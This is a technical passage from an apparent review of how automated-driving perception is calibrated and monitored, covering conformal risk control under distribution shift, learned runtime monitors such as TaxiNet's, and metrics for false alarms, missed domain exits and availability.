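The guarantee holds only on average, over both the new input and the random choice of calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. In the earlier case with 999 examples, nearly half of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true rate of accepted errors is above 1%, and about 7% would give a rate above 1.5%. The rule can work with as few as 99 examples if the threshold lets through no errors, but the true rate would then exceed 1% for 37% of calibration sets. The 299 failure-free tests in earlier sections reduce the chance of a true rate above 1% to 5%, which is the kind of assurance a safety case usually needs.

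### Errors among accepted inputs

The loss in the example counts an error only if the model accepts the input, but the rule divides by all inputs, including the declined ones. If the threshold declines half of them, a 1% limit on accepted errors allows a 2% error rate among accepted inputs. With 9 errors in about 500 accepted calibration examples, the measured rate among accepted inputs is 1.8%. This rate matters more for safety because the vehicle acts on those inputs.

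Developers can't apply the rule directly to that rate, because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If a model accepts 100 inputs and gets one wrong, the rate is 1%. A stricter threshold might remove 50 correct answers and keep the error, which raises the rate to 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise this way, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum whatever limit the developers set. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps and shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that leaving out one example makes little difference to the result. A loss that never rises is automatically stable, but other losses need a separate proof of stability.

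Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, make acceptance a stage of its own. Their method first sets a threshold that accepts a target share of inputs. It then applies the calibration rule to the accepted examples alone, and enlarges the model's prediction sets until few enough of them leave out the truth. With 499 accepted examples and a 1% limit, at most 4 sets may do so, because (4 + 1) / 500 = 1%. (When the numbers divide less neatly, the paper's formula rounds up and can allow one error too many. With 450 accepted examples it also allows 4, although 5 / 451 is 1.1%.)

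Calculating the acceptance threshold from the calibration examples alone breaks exchangeability, because the threshold then depends on those examples but not on the new input. One version of the method, SCRC-T, therefore recalculates the threshold for every new input, using the calibration examples and that input together. This requires a lot of computation for a vehicle that processes many images a second.

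The other version, SCRC-I, calculates its thresholds once and adds a safety margin. At 95% confidence and with 999 calibration examples, the margin is at least 4.7 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 1% limit. To meet that limit with a model that accepts half its inputs, developers would need nearly 90,000 calibration examples, even if the model got none of the accepted ones wrong. Xu and colleagues tested both versions on small photographs and on images of the retina, mostly with a limit of 10%, and both stayed within it. They did not test on driving data, and a 10% limit is far looser than a driving system would need.

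### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A threshold set in familiar conditions may not work elsewhere. Müller, Radev and colleagues tested how much such a threshold still helps in unfamiliar conditions. They used six collections of images, each divided into several types, and trained networks on all types but one. For example, a network trained on photographs, paintings and sketches had to classify cartoons. They ran 2,592 experiments, combining 32 such tasks with nine kinds of classifier and nine scores. They set the threshold for each score so that the network accepted 95% of images from the familiar types.

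Two of the scores show the range of results. One is the distance between an image's learned features and those of the nearest training images, and the other is the probability of the top answer. All figures are medians, and gains are in percentage points relative to accepting every unfamiliar image.

| Images | Gain, feature distance | Accepted | Gain, top probability | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
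| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 11 | 66% | 7 | 84% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 8 | 82% | 8 | 84% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2 | 87% | 2 | 93% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in new places) | 32 | 37% | 4 | 85% |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 4 | 85% | 3 | 94% |
| SVIRO (back seats of new car models) | 4 | 28% | 4 | 60% |

Accuracy generally rose as the networks declined more images, so the scores carry information about errors, but the size of the gain varied widely. On the wildlife images, the networks gave high probabilities to many wrong answers, so the threshold on top probability accepted 85% of the images and removed few errors. Feature distance worked much better there, but it declined nearly two thirds of the images. On the car seats, feature distance declined 72% of the images and raised accuracy by four points.

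Even with feature distance, accuracy among accepted images matched accuracy on familiar data for only two of the six collections. On the others it was 6 to 13 points lower. Müller, Radev and colleagues also converted each score into a probability of error and set the threshold to match the accuracy on familiar data. With one of the scores, this worked in most cases, but the networks then accepted few images, and accuracy on some tasks was still well below the target. Networks trained to cope with new conditions did no better inside their competence regions than ordinary ones.

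### Artificial weather and graded shifts

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for vehicle perception that uses two thresholds. The first comes from conformal prediction and determines which answers go into the prediction set. The second determines when the system declines, and they choose it to catch as many unreliable predictions as possible while rejecting few reliable ones. Only the first threshold has a guarantee, so the method doesn't bound the error rate among accepted inputs. They also calibrate the second threshold on scores that use the true label, which a vehicle doesn't know while driving.

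The tests added artificial rain, fog, snow and motion blur to two collections of photographs and one of three-dimensional shapes. None of the data came from roads. The prediction sets were supposed to include the correct answer at least 90% of the time, but on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the rate fell from 92.3% to 77.2% as blur increased. The paper's headline result is that the system declined between 13.5% and 63.4% of inputs as conditions deteriorated, but those two figures come from different collections. On CIFAR-100, the share declined rose from 27% to 58% with blur, while on ImageNet, a larger collection, the system declined about half of the images from the start.

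Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, such as the output of a power plant, while increasing the shift between training and test data in steps. Each method had to give intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time. When training and test data came from the same conditions, the conformal methods' intervals contained it at least 94.6% of the time on every data set. Under the hardest shift, such as training on the cooler three quarters of the power plant's hours and testing on the hottest quarter, the 11 methods that always gave an interval averaged between 40% and 75%.

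The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, tries to correct for the shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. Suppose a developer calibrates on 950 dry examples and 50 wet ones, but half of the driving in a new city is wet. Each dry example then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53, and each wet one a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The weights add up to 1,000, and a new wet input adds another 10. A 1% limit allows a total loss of 1% of 1,010, or 10.1, and the new input uses up 10 of that in advance. Only 0.1 is left, which is less than the weight of any calibration example, so the threshold for wet inputs can't let through a single calibration error. With 40 wet examples instead of 50, no threshold would meet the limit, and the system would have to decline every wet input.

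Lawal and colleagues found the same behaviour, with the weighted method declining 85% of inputs on average under the hardest shift. Declining is sensible when the calibration data contain little information about the new conditions, but the answers the method did give weren't always reliable. On a concrete-strength data set, it answered only 3% of cases, and only 67% of the intervals it gave contained the true value. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in how inputs relate to true values, such as when an ageing sensor gives a different reading in the same conditions.

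### Frames are not independent examples

Driving recordings violate exchangeability even when the weather stays the same. At ten frames a second, 999 frames cover about 100 seconds, and most of them show the same cars on the same road, so they contain far less information than 999 separate encounters. Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mistake on records from aircraft engines. When they split records from the same engine between the training data and the calibration set, the share of one method's intervals that contained the true value on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. In the group of records where the method did worst, it fell from 90% to 78%. The intervals also became narrower, which made them look more precise.

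Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, provide the most direct test on driving data. They combined four networks that detect cars in lidar recordings and rejected detections on which the networks disagreed or had low confidence. To limit the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames, they chose the rejection threshold with Learn then Test. This method, which is related to conformal risk control, keeps the error rate within the limit with a stated confidence. They then transferred the threshold unchanged from near cars to far ones, from clear weather to rain, and between two data sets with separately trained detectors.

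At a 1% limit and 95% confidence, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent units without a wrong accepted detection, and checking it under another condition takes 368 under Patel and Jung's stricter test. Their validation data contained thousands of frames but only 150 separate scenes in one data set and 45 drives in the other. Of their 240 transfer tests, 168 were conclusive when they treated each frame as independent, but only 5 were when they counted whole recordings, all at a looser limit of 10%. Counting frames could easily lead a developer to mistake inconclusive evidence for conclusive evidence.

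The frame-based results still show that a threshold chosen in clear weather can fail in rain. In one test with a 10% limit, keeping the clear-weather threshold raised the average share of wrong detections from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. Checking only how well the score ranks detections would have missed this problem, because the score separated right from wrong detections about as well as before. However, the rain scenes contained more wrong detections, and these were distributed differently across the frames.

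The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit each kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Some met it by accepting almost nothing, since a frame without accepted detections counts as having no errors. Rejecting a correct detection removes a car from the planner's input, so Patel and Jung also call for a limit on missed objects.

### Weather averages and missed objects

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used conformal risk control to limit the average share of objects a camera detector misses per image to 20%. They tested it on real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, so here too a limit on the average can hide a condition that exceeds it. With a threshold calibrated on clear days in another data set, it missed 28% to 36% at night.

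Calibrating separately for each condition kept the detector within the 20% limit in every condition, but at night it produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. The detector has to accept more uncertain detections to limit misses and reject more of them to limit false alarms. When the score separates correct detections from false alarms poorly, no threshold can satisfy both limits.

Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to know which condition it is in, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably recognise fog from the camera alone. Each condition needs its own calibration data as well. For the motorway feature's 35 cells of rain and speed, a 1% limit would require at least 3,465 independent examples. That minimum would provide only the weaker guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets.

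Some errors remain at every threshold. Taylor and colleagues' detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects even when it accepted almost every candidate, so no calibration could guarantee a lower miss rate. As *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) points out, a missed vehicle "has no box to score". A confidence score for the whole image, a second sensor, or a monitor trained on the system's own failures might still reveal the danger. The next section covers such monitors.

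### Declining while the vehicle is moving

A program that reads X-rays can decline an image and leave it for a doctor to look at later, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second whether or not its detector has an answer. Lawal and colleagues write that abstention "transfers the decision rather than resolving the uncertainty", and in a driverless car the decision has to go to another part of the system. If the detector processes ten images a second and declines one in 1,000, it hands over a decision every 100 seconds on average. The vehicle can't stop that often. A later section covers the consequences of such alarms.

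Another option is to keep the uncertain answer and drive more cautiously. Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, calibrate how far a predicted obstacle position may be from the true one and pass the resulting set of positions to the vehicle's controller, which plans a path that allows for this error. Their version of the calibration rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so that a few large errors aren't averaged out by many small ones. In simulations with stationary and moving obstacles, the vehicle drove more safely than with a controller that relied on an inaccurate estimate of the uncertainty.

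For the motorway feature, this would mean leaving a larger gap when spray makes the position of the car ahead uncertain. This suits driving better than a yes-or-no threshold because the vehicle can become gradually more cautious as uncertainty grows. The approach still depends on calibration data that resemble the current drive. If the set of possible positions fills the lane, the vehicle has no path left and must slow down or stop.

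## Learning a monitor that recognises the boundary while driving

A performance boundary is useful on the road only if the vehicle can tell whether current conditions fall within it. The motorway feature's limit, $v + 7r \le 130$, uses two quantities that a car can measure. But a simulator also provides information that a car can't sense, such as the exact friction of the road or the presence of a pedestrian the detector has missed. A vehicle can't apply a boundary that developers have defined in terms of exact friction. Some researchers therefore use simulated runs to train a runtime monitor that relies only on signals available while driving.

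### Conditions the vehicle cannot measure

Suppose that rain of 3 mm/h falls on two kinds of road that look the same to the vehicle's sensors. On the 90% of roads with a sound surface, the feature fails in 0.2% of scenarios. On the 10% with a worn surface, it fails in 5%. The best risk estimate from the available signals is the average,

$$0.9 \times 0.2\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.68\%.$$

With a 1% limit, the monitor gives no warning on either road, even though the failure rate on the worn road is five times the limit. More training data won't help, because both roads produce identical signals. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) calls a monitor that makes the best possible estimate from its signals the ideal monitor, and points out that even this monitor can misjudge the risk. The remedy is to add another signal, such as wheel slip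 or a map of worn surfaces.

### Learning from simulated runs

Torfah, Junges and colleagues built a monitor for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline (*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, 2021). They treated the network as a black box. They specified the possible weather, times of day and starting positions in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, and ran 500 simulations. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there.

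They then reduced each run to signals that a monitor could trust, such as weather and time of day. They left out the camera images and the network's own output, because a monitor based on unreliable signals would be unreliable too.

Next, Torfah and colleagues cut the runs into short windows and labelled each by what happened afterwards, so that the monitor would learn to predict trouble instead of reporting it. They labelled a window safe if, after a delay of 5 time steps, the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of the next 10. Identical windows can have different outcomes, as on the two wet roads. Developers can cautiously label all such windows unsafe, or average their outcomes. Torfah and colleagues then trained a decision tree on the labelled windows, weighting the errors so that it gave more false alarms but missed fewer dangerous situations.

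The first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors, but the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers added skid marks to the signals and lengthened the window to ten steps. The new monitor switched to a backup controller after ten steps over skid marks, then back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed them.

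The failures suggested that an attribute was missing, but people had to work out which one. The simulation supplied information about skid marks, which a real aircraft would need some way to detect. The case study describes example runs without giving failure rates, so it doesn't show how much safer the monitor made the aircraft.

### Refining the monitor with its own mistakes

The same group published a fuller method for learning domain monitors in 2022 and applied it to automated driving. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis, restates its definitions and tests a variation of it. The method treats the operating domain as a set of signal histories:

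$$D = \{\sigma : \text{every run that produces } \sigma \text{ stays safe for the next } d \text{ steps}\}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is what the vehicle has observed so far, and $d$ is the prediction horizon, or how far ahead the monitor has to look. The definition is much stricter than a 1% limit, because a single possible failure excludes the whole history. It would exclude rain of 3 mm/h on both roads above. Cluitmans notes that a monitor would have to raise an alarm even if only 0.1% of the possible continuations ended badly, which may be too disruptive in practice.

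Developers can only approximate this set. They train a first monitor on labelled runs, then run the system again with the monitor active. They look for dangers the monitor missed and alarms it raised unnecessarily, add these counterexamples to the training data and retrain. They repeat this until the monitor is good enough. Unnecessary alarms are hard to identify because the car brakes after an alarm, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Cluitmans therefore measured how often the monitor raised any alarm, alongside how often the car crashed.

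The thesis simulates a car near a parked car in three scenarios. The monitor receives the distance and closing speed at each front corner of the car, plus the steering angle, and has to predict a collision one second ahead. Each of the 50 training cycles added 2,000 runs.

In the easiest scenario, the monitor also received a signal showing whether the two cars were in the same lane, which by design determined whether they would crash. No collisions occurred. In the second scenario, without that signal, the share of runs with a collision fell to almost zero after about 20 cycles. In the third, the car had to pull out from behind the parked one. Collisions were rare, but in some later cycles the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run, so the car could hardly ever complete the manoeuvre. Cluitmans suspects overfitting and considers the monitors from the early cycles better overall. Adding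 counterexamples can thus make a monitor less useful, and developers need to track both the collision rate and the alarm rate to notice.

In 2023 the group combined several monitors into an ensemble. Cluitmans describes doing this with either a majority vote among decision trees or a rule that picks the action with the least risk. The group proved that the bound on an ensemble's estimated risk of misclassification falls exponentially as monitors are added. For example, if monitors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time with three monitors and 0.9% with five. But monitors trained on the same signals tend to fail in the same cases. An ensemble of trees that all lacked information about the skid marks would probably have voted to keep TaxiNet in control.

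### What conformance testing establishes

In the refinement loop, conformance testing means comparing the monitor's output with what the system does in new runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, 2,000 random runs put the measured error rate within about three percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. Getting within one point takes about 18,400 runs. The bound applies to runs from the same simulator with the same mix of conditions. Once the developers add the counterexamples to the training data, they need new runs for the next test. They also have to count missed dangers separately, because failures are so rare that missing them barely changes the overall error rate.

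Skurka and colleagues use the term for a different check. They first learn a model of the system's hidden states (such as the true positions of vehicles), the probabilities of moving between them, and the signals each state produces. Limited data leave the probabilities uncertain, so the model gives a range for each one. The monitor then reports the highest risk these ranges allow. If the developers of the motorway feature know only that between 5% and 20% of roads are worn, the risk in rain of 3 mm/h is between 0.44% and 1.16%. The monitor raises an alarm because the upper figure exceeds 1%.

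The conformance test measures the average gap between the highest and lowest risk. If the gap is too wide, the method runs more simulations in the states where its estimates are least certain. A narrow gap shows that the model has enough data, but not that it contains the right states. When the researchers left some state variables out of a toy model based on snakes and ladders, the monitor underestimated the risk for some signal histories.

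Giving each probability a range instead of a single value makes the monitor more cautious. In a test with two robots, the monitor with single values underestimated the risk for almost half of the histories, while the one with ranges almost never did. The monitor with ranges also beat two monitors that learned directly from the signals, but both were weak baselines, since one was a simple regression and the other was meant for systems without randomness. No method came close to the ideal monitor on an aircraft-landing model with more than 10,000 states, and city traffic would need a far larger model.

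### Training on deliberately degraded images

A monitor can also learn to recognise from the camera image itself that conditions are too poor for a network. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs. They added artificial haze by mixing each pixel $x$ with a haze colour $C$,

$$x' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C,$$

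where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the haze. They also blurred the images. Five levels of each effect gave 25 versions of a set of 4,110 images.

The network read 98% of the original signs correctly. The researchers measured its accuracy on each version of the signs and used the result to assign that version to one of three driving modes. Above 70%, the vehicle drives normally. Between 40% and 70%, it lowers its top speed to give the system more time, and below 40% it hands over control or stops. Fifteen versions fell into the first mode, seven into the second and three into the third. A second network then learned to predict the mode from a single image and was right 92% of the time. Always predicting normal driving would have been right 60% of the time.

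This approach needs no fog sensor, and the monitor can recognise combinations of haze and blur whatever causes them. Unlike out-of-distribution detection, it uses measured performance, so an unusual image doesn't trigger an alarm if the network still copes with that kind of image. But the labels describe a level of degradation, not each image. At the 70% threshold, the monitor would report normal conditions while the network misread three signs in ten. (The thresholds are only illustrative.)

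The 92% is probably optimistic. The researchers shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and test data. The test images also had the same five levels of haze and blur as the training images. Real fog thickens with distance instead of covering an image evenly, and Vardal and colleagues plan to study such uneven effects.

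### Readable rules for unreliable perception

The monitor for speed signs is itself a neural network, so an assessor can't easily check its reasoning. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn fuzzy rules that people can read. Their method groups images by conditions such as weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. Each group has a typical example, called a prototype, and a width $\sigma$. An image at distance $\delta$ from the prototype belongs to the group to the degree

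$$\mu = \frac{1}{1 + \delta^2/\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.5 at one width and 0.1 at three. A rule then predicts from the conditions whether the detector will miss an object.

Salvi and colleagues trained the rules using the results of the object detector YOLOv5 on 6,127 road images from BDD100K. The method found ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection, one on clear nights and one on overcast days, both on city streets. They turned the groups into an ODD statement that includes most weather and all times of day, then excludes the two unreliable groups. However, each exclusion gives a single value for brightness, contrast and clearness instead of a range. Almost no image would match those values exactly, so the statement excludes almost nothing if read literally. They acknowledge that one prototype may not represent its whole group.

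They also tested the rules as a runtime monitor on images inside this domain that they hadn't used for training. The table covers hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. The first column is derived from the paper's figures for hazards caught and remaining.

| Monitor | Share of hazardous misses caught | Images rejected without need |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
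| Gaussian naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

A monitor that rejects 40% of images at random should catch about 40% of the hazards, so only the neural network did better than chance, and only slightly. The fuzzy rules caught no hazards, yet the paper's abstract says they increase safety more than other monitors while maintaining availability. Salvi and colleagues argue that the domain already excluded the worst conditions, leaving little to gain, but the other monitors, including the random one, caught hazards inside the same domain. The comparison uses about a dozen hazardous images, too few to establish which monitor is best. The readable fuzzy rules look more useful for drafting a domain than for protecting a vehicle on the road.

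### Reading declared conditions from images

All the monitors described so far are designed to predict failure. A declared domain also needs a monitor that checks its stated conditions, but there is no dedicated sensor for some of them, such as a missing lane marking or a damaged road surface. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process images together with text, could recognise such conditions without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions and objects, including road markings, signs and types of weather.

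When prompted with a plain list of labels, GPT-4o found 40% of the conditions. The best prompt split the task among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, and told each to reason through set criteria. This raised the share to 73%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached. The same approach did better on a public set of street scenes with fewer, more common categories, where GPT-4o found 92% of the objects and 82% of its detections were correct.

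Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a monitor on board, because a missed condition could let the system drive where it shouldn't. They see such models as useful for checking routes in advance, where people can correct mistakes. Newer models than these two may well detect more conditions, but the best prompt used more than 24,000 tokens of instructions and required submitting each image five times, which is a lot of computation for a check that a moving car has to repeat constantly. Most of the images show daytime scenes. Each image has only one label, so the main test can't measure how often a model reports conditions that aren't there.

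### When the two kinds of monitor disagree

A monitor that checks declared conditions and one that predicts failure can disagree even when both work correctly. Suppose the declared domain for TaxiNet permits taxiing in daylight and clear weather. At three on a sunny afternoon, the first monitor finds every condition satisfied, but the second raises an alarm because the aircraft's shadow is likely to cause errors in the network's output. If the domain excluded overcast skies, TaxiNet would stay off on very cloudy afternoons, even though the learned monitor raised far fewer alarms then.

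The vehicle needs both monitors. A regulator can read the declared conditions and check whether the vehicle obeys them. The failure monitor can catch dangers inside the domain, but the vehicle shouldn't be allowed to drive outside the domain just because this monitor raises no alarm. Following whichever monitor is stricter is the safe choice, though it causes more interruptions.

Developers can also fix the weakness that causes the alarms. In an earlier study of TaxiNet, researchers retrained the network on images from the times when shadows had impaired its performance, and the shadows no longer had this effect. A monitor trained on the old network would still raise alarms every sunny afternoon, so developers have to retrain or at least retest the monitor whenever they change the model.

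### Warning early enough to respond

A correct alarm doesn't help if it comes too late for the car to respond. In Cluitmans's second scenario, every collision followed a late alarm, and the car always stopped in time when the alarm came a full second ahead. Torfah and colleagues base the prediction horizon on how long the response takes.

For emergency braking, the minimum is easy to calculate. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. If it would otherwise hit a stationary object after $t$ seconds, the object is $vt$ away, so the car can stop in time only if

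$$t \ge \frac{v}{2a}.$$

A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 0.9 seconds of warning at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h, plus any delay before the brakes act. A one-second horizon might therefore be enough in a city but not on a motorway.

A handover to a person takes longer, so the monitor has to predict further ahead, which produces more false alarms. Suppose the motorway feature is travelling at 95 km/h, where its limit is 5 mm/h of rain, and the rain is increasing by 0.1 mm/h every second. If the monitor needs three seconds to measure the rain and the driver needs ten to take over, the alarm has to start at 3.7 mm/h. Every shower that builds up this way and peaks between 3.7 and 5 mm/h would cause a handover, although the feature never left its domain.

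### Restricting the domain instead of stopping

In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) proposed narrowing the domain while the vehicle drives, so an alarm doesn't have to end the trip. Colwell's related thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018), describes the mechanism. The vehicle stores a representation of its ODD and, after a fault, changes it to match what the system can still do. The response then depends on the remaining functions and the current surroundings. Colwell implemented the approach on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle as a proof of concept.

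Suppose a radar fault tightens the motorway feature's limit from $v + 7r \le 130$ to $v + 7r \le 100$. On a dry road at 95 km/h, the vehicle can continue as before. In rain of 2 mm/h, it has to slow to 86 km/h. In rain of 6 mm/h, the limit would be 58 km/h, below the slowest speed the developers tested, so the vehicle has to hand over or stop. Without runtime restriction, the fault might force a stop in all three cases.

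The same mechanism could respond to a failure monitor. The middle mode in Vardal and colleagues' example, which lowers the top speed when haze or blur makes signs hard to read, is a simple version of this. In both cases, developers need evidence that the vehicle drives safely within the smaller domain, so they have to find a competence region for each degraded state. Ten components that can each work or fail have 1,024 combinations, far too many to test separately. Developers could group faults with similar effects, such as all those that shorten the detection range, and use the strictest limit in each group. The vehicle would still have to stop when it encountered a combination they hadn't tested.

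## Measuring missed exits, false alarms and lost service

A missed exit is a domain exit that the runtime monitor doesn't flag early enough for the vehicle to respond. A false alarm is an alarm with no exit during it or within the period the monitor is meant to predict. Warning time is the interval between an alarm and the exit. A few seconds may be enough for emergency braking but not for a handover to a driver, so the same exit can count as detected for braking but missed for a handover. Availability is the share of intended driving time during which the system is allowed to drive. Any alarm that interrupts the drive reduces availability, even if the alarm is correct.

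### Rare exits and frequent alarms

Suppose, with invented figures, that the motorway feature leaves its domain 0.01 times per hour. Its monitor catches 90% of these exits and raises 0.1 false alarms per hour. In 1,000 hours, the feature leaves its domain ten times. The monitor catches nine of these exits, misses one and raises 100 false alarms. Nine of its 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real. If each alarm interrupts automated driving for five minutes, the total loss is 545 minutes, or 0.9% of the driving time.

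The 8% depends on the route as well as the monitor. On a route where exits are ten times as common, the same monitor would raise 90 real alarms for every 100 false ones, so 47% of its alarms would be real. To reach 47% on the original route, the developers would have to reduce false alarms to one per 100 hours.

Missed exits also take much longer to measure than false alarms. Thirty hours without a false alarm show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.1 per hour. To show with the same confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of exits, the developers need 29 exits without a miss, which would take about 2,900 hours on the road. They will probably have to stage most exits in simulation or on a test track, and the measured catch rate will then depend on which exits they stage.

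### Counting events instead of frames

Many of the tests described so far score a monitor on each image separately. At ten frames a second, 100 hours of driving contain 3.6 million frames. If the vehicle leaves its domain for just one minute in that time, only 600 frames are outside it. A monitor that never raises an alarm is therefore right on 99.98% of frames.

Reporting the two kinds of error separately helps, but frame counts can still be misleading. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of frames makes 36 errors an hour, which could be one alarm lasting 3.6 seconds or 36 separate interruptions. A monitor that flags only the second half of the one-minute exit catches half of the frames but warns 30 seconds too late. Another monitor might flag only a single frame, just before the exit, and still give the vehicle enough warning.

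Errors in the monitored system raise the same problem. In Salvi and colleagues' example of a stopped car ahead, the tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Their safety argument uses a frame-level miss rate of about 23% and cautiously assumes that every miss causes a crash. If misses were independent, 14 in a row would occur about once in 800 million sequences. But a detector that misses a car in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so the true crash rate lies between these extremes, and developers can find it only by looking at whole sequences.

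### Scoring a monitor by its effect on the vehicle

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three scores that compare the system with and without its monitor. They give each prediction a safety return $S$, which is low if the prediction leads to danger, and a mission return $M$, which is low if it costs the vehicle progress. Averaged over the test data, the scores are

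$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= S_{\text{monitored}} - S_{\text{unmonitored}},\\
\text{residual hazard} &= S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{monitored}},\\
\text{availability cost} &= M_{\text{unmonitored}} - M_{\text{monitored}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here "perfect" refers to a model that makes no errors. The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored model, so dividing the gain by this sum gives the share of the hazard that the monitor removes. A negative gain means the monitor makes the system more dangerous.

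The scores depend on the returns developers assign. If every misread traffic sign gets the same return, mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit counts as much as mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit.

Guerin and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on a simulated car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera images with effects such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or if detected objects appeared more suddenly than was plausible.

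| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when scored on individual images, and it rejected only 6.5% of images unnecessarily. Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced driving time by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The loss would be much smaller in ordinary driving, where images are rarely this bad and a car can set off again. The accident figure is also rough, since only about eight runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor.

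False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and a monitor rejected zones that appeared to contain roads or buildings. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when scored on each candidate zone, but only 34% when scored on where the drone would finally land. When the monitor wrongly rejected a good zone, there was sometimes no other safe one, and the drone had to open its parachute wherever it was.

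Testers can evaluate a vehicle's monitor by running the same scenarios with and without it, then counting the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it makes. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes this kind of comparison as a way to measure both added safety and lost availability.

### Combining three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues applied the three scores to the runway detector described earlier, which got about a fifth of ordinary test images wrong. They combined three monitors. The domain monitor checks the declared operating conditions, the out-of-distribution monitor uses image properties, and the out-of-model-scope monitor uses the network's internal signals. The domain and out-of-distribution monitors run first because they can reject an image before the network processes it.

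| Monitors used | Share of errors caught | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 23% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 6.6% |
| Domain and out-of-model-scope | 37% | 20.3% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41%. The monitors catch partly different errors, which is a reason to combine them, but adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two caught more errors only because it rejected more images. About 18% of the extra rejections were errors, the same share as among the images the other two had accepted.

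That monitor did much better on heavily damaged images, so a developer might still want it for sensor faults or extreme weather. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is too low for safety-critical use.

### Predicting collisions for four planners

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms per minute of driving, which is closer to what a passenger would experience. They tested monitors on four planners, UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, which each turn sensor data into a planned path with one large network. Their best monitor, RiskMonitor-G, uses the planner's internal signals and compares the planned path with the predicted paths of other road users.

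The test data were 150 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each, 50 minutes in total. The researchers labelled a moment dangerous if the path planned for the next three seconds came within one metre of where another road user actually went. They joined consecutive dangerous moments into a "collision episode" and consecutive alarms into one alarm event. They counted an episode as caught if the monitor raised an alarm during it or in the three seconds before it. They counted an alarm event as false if no dangerous moment occurred during it or in the three seconds after it.

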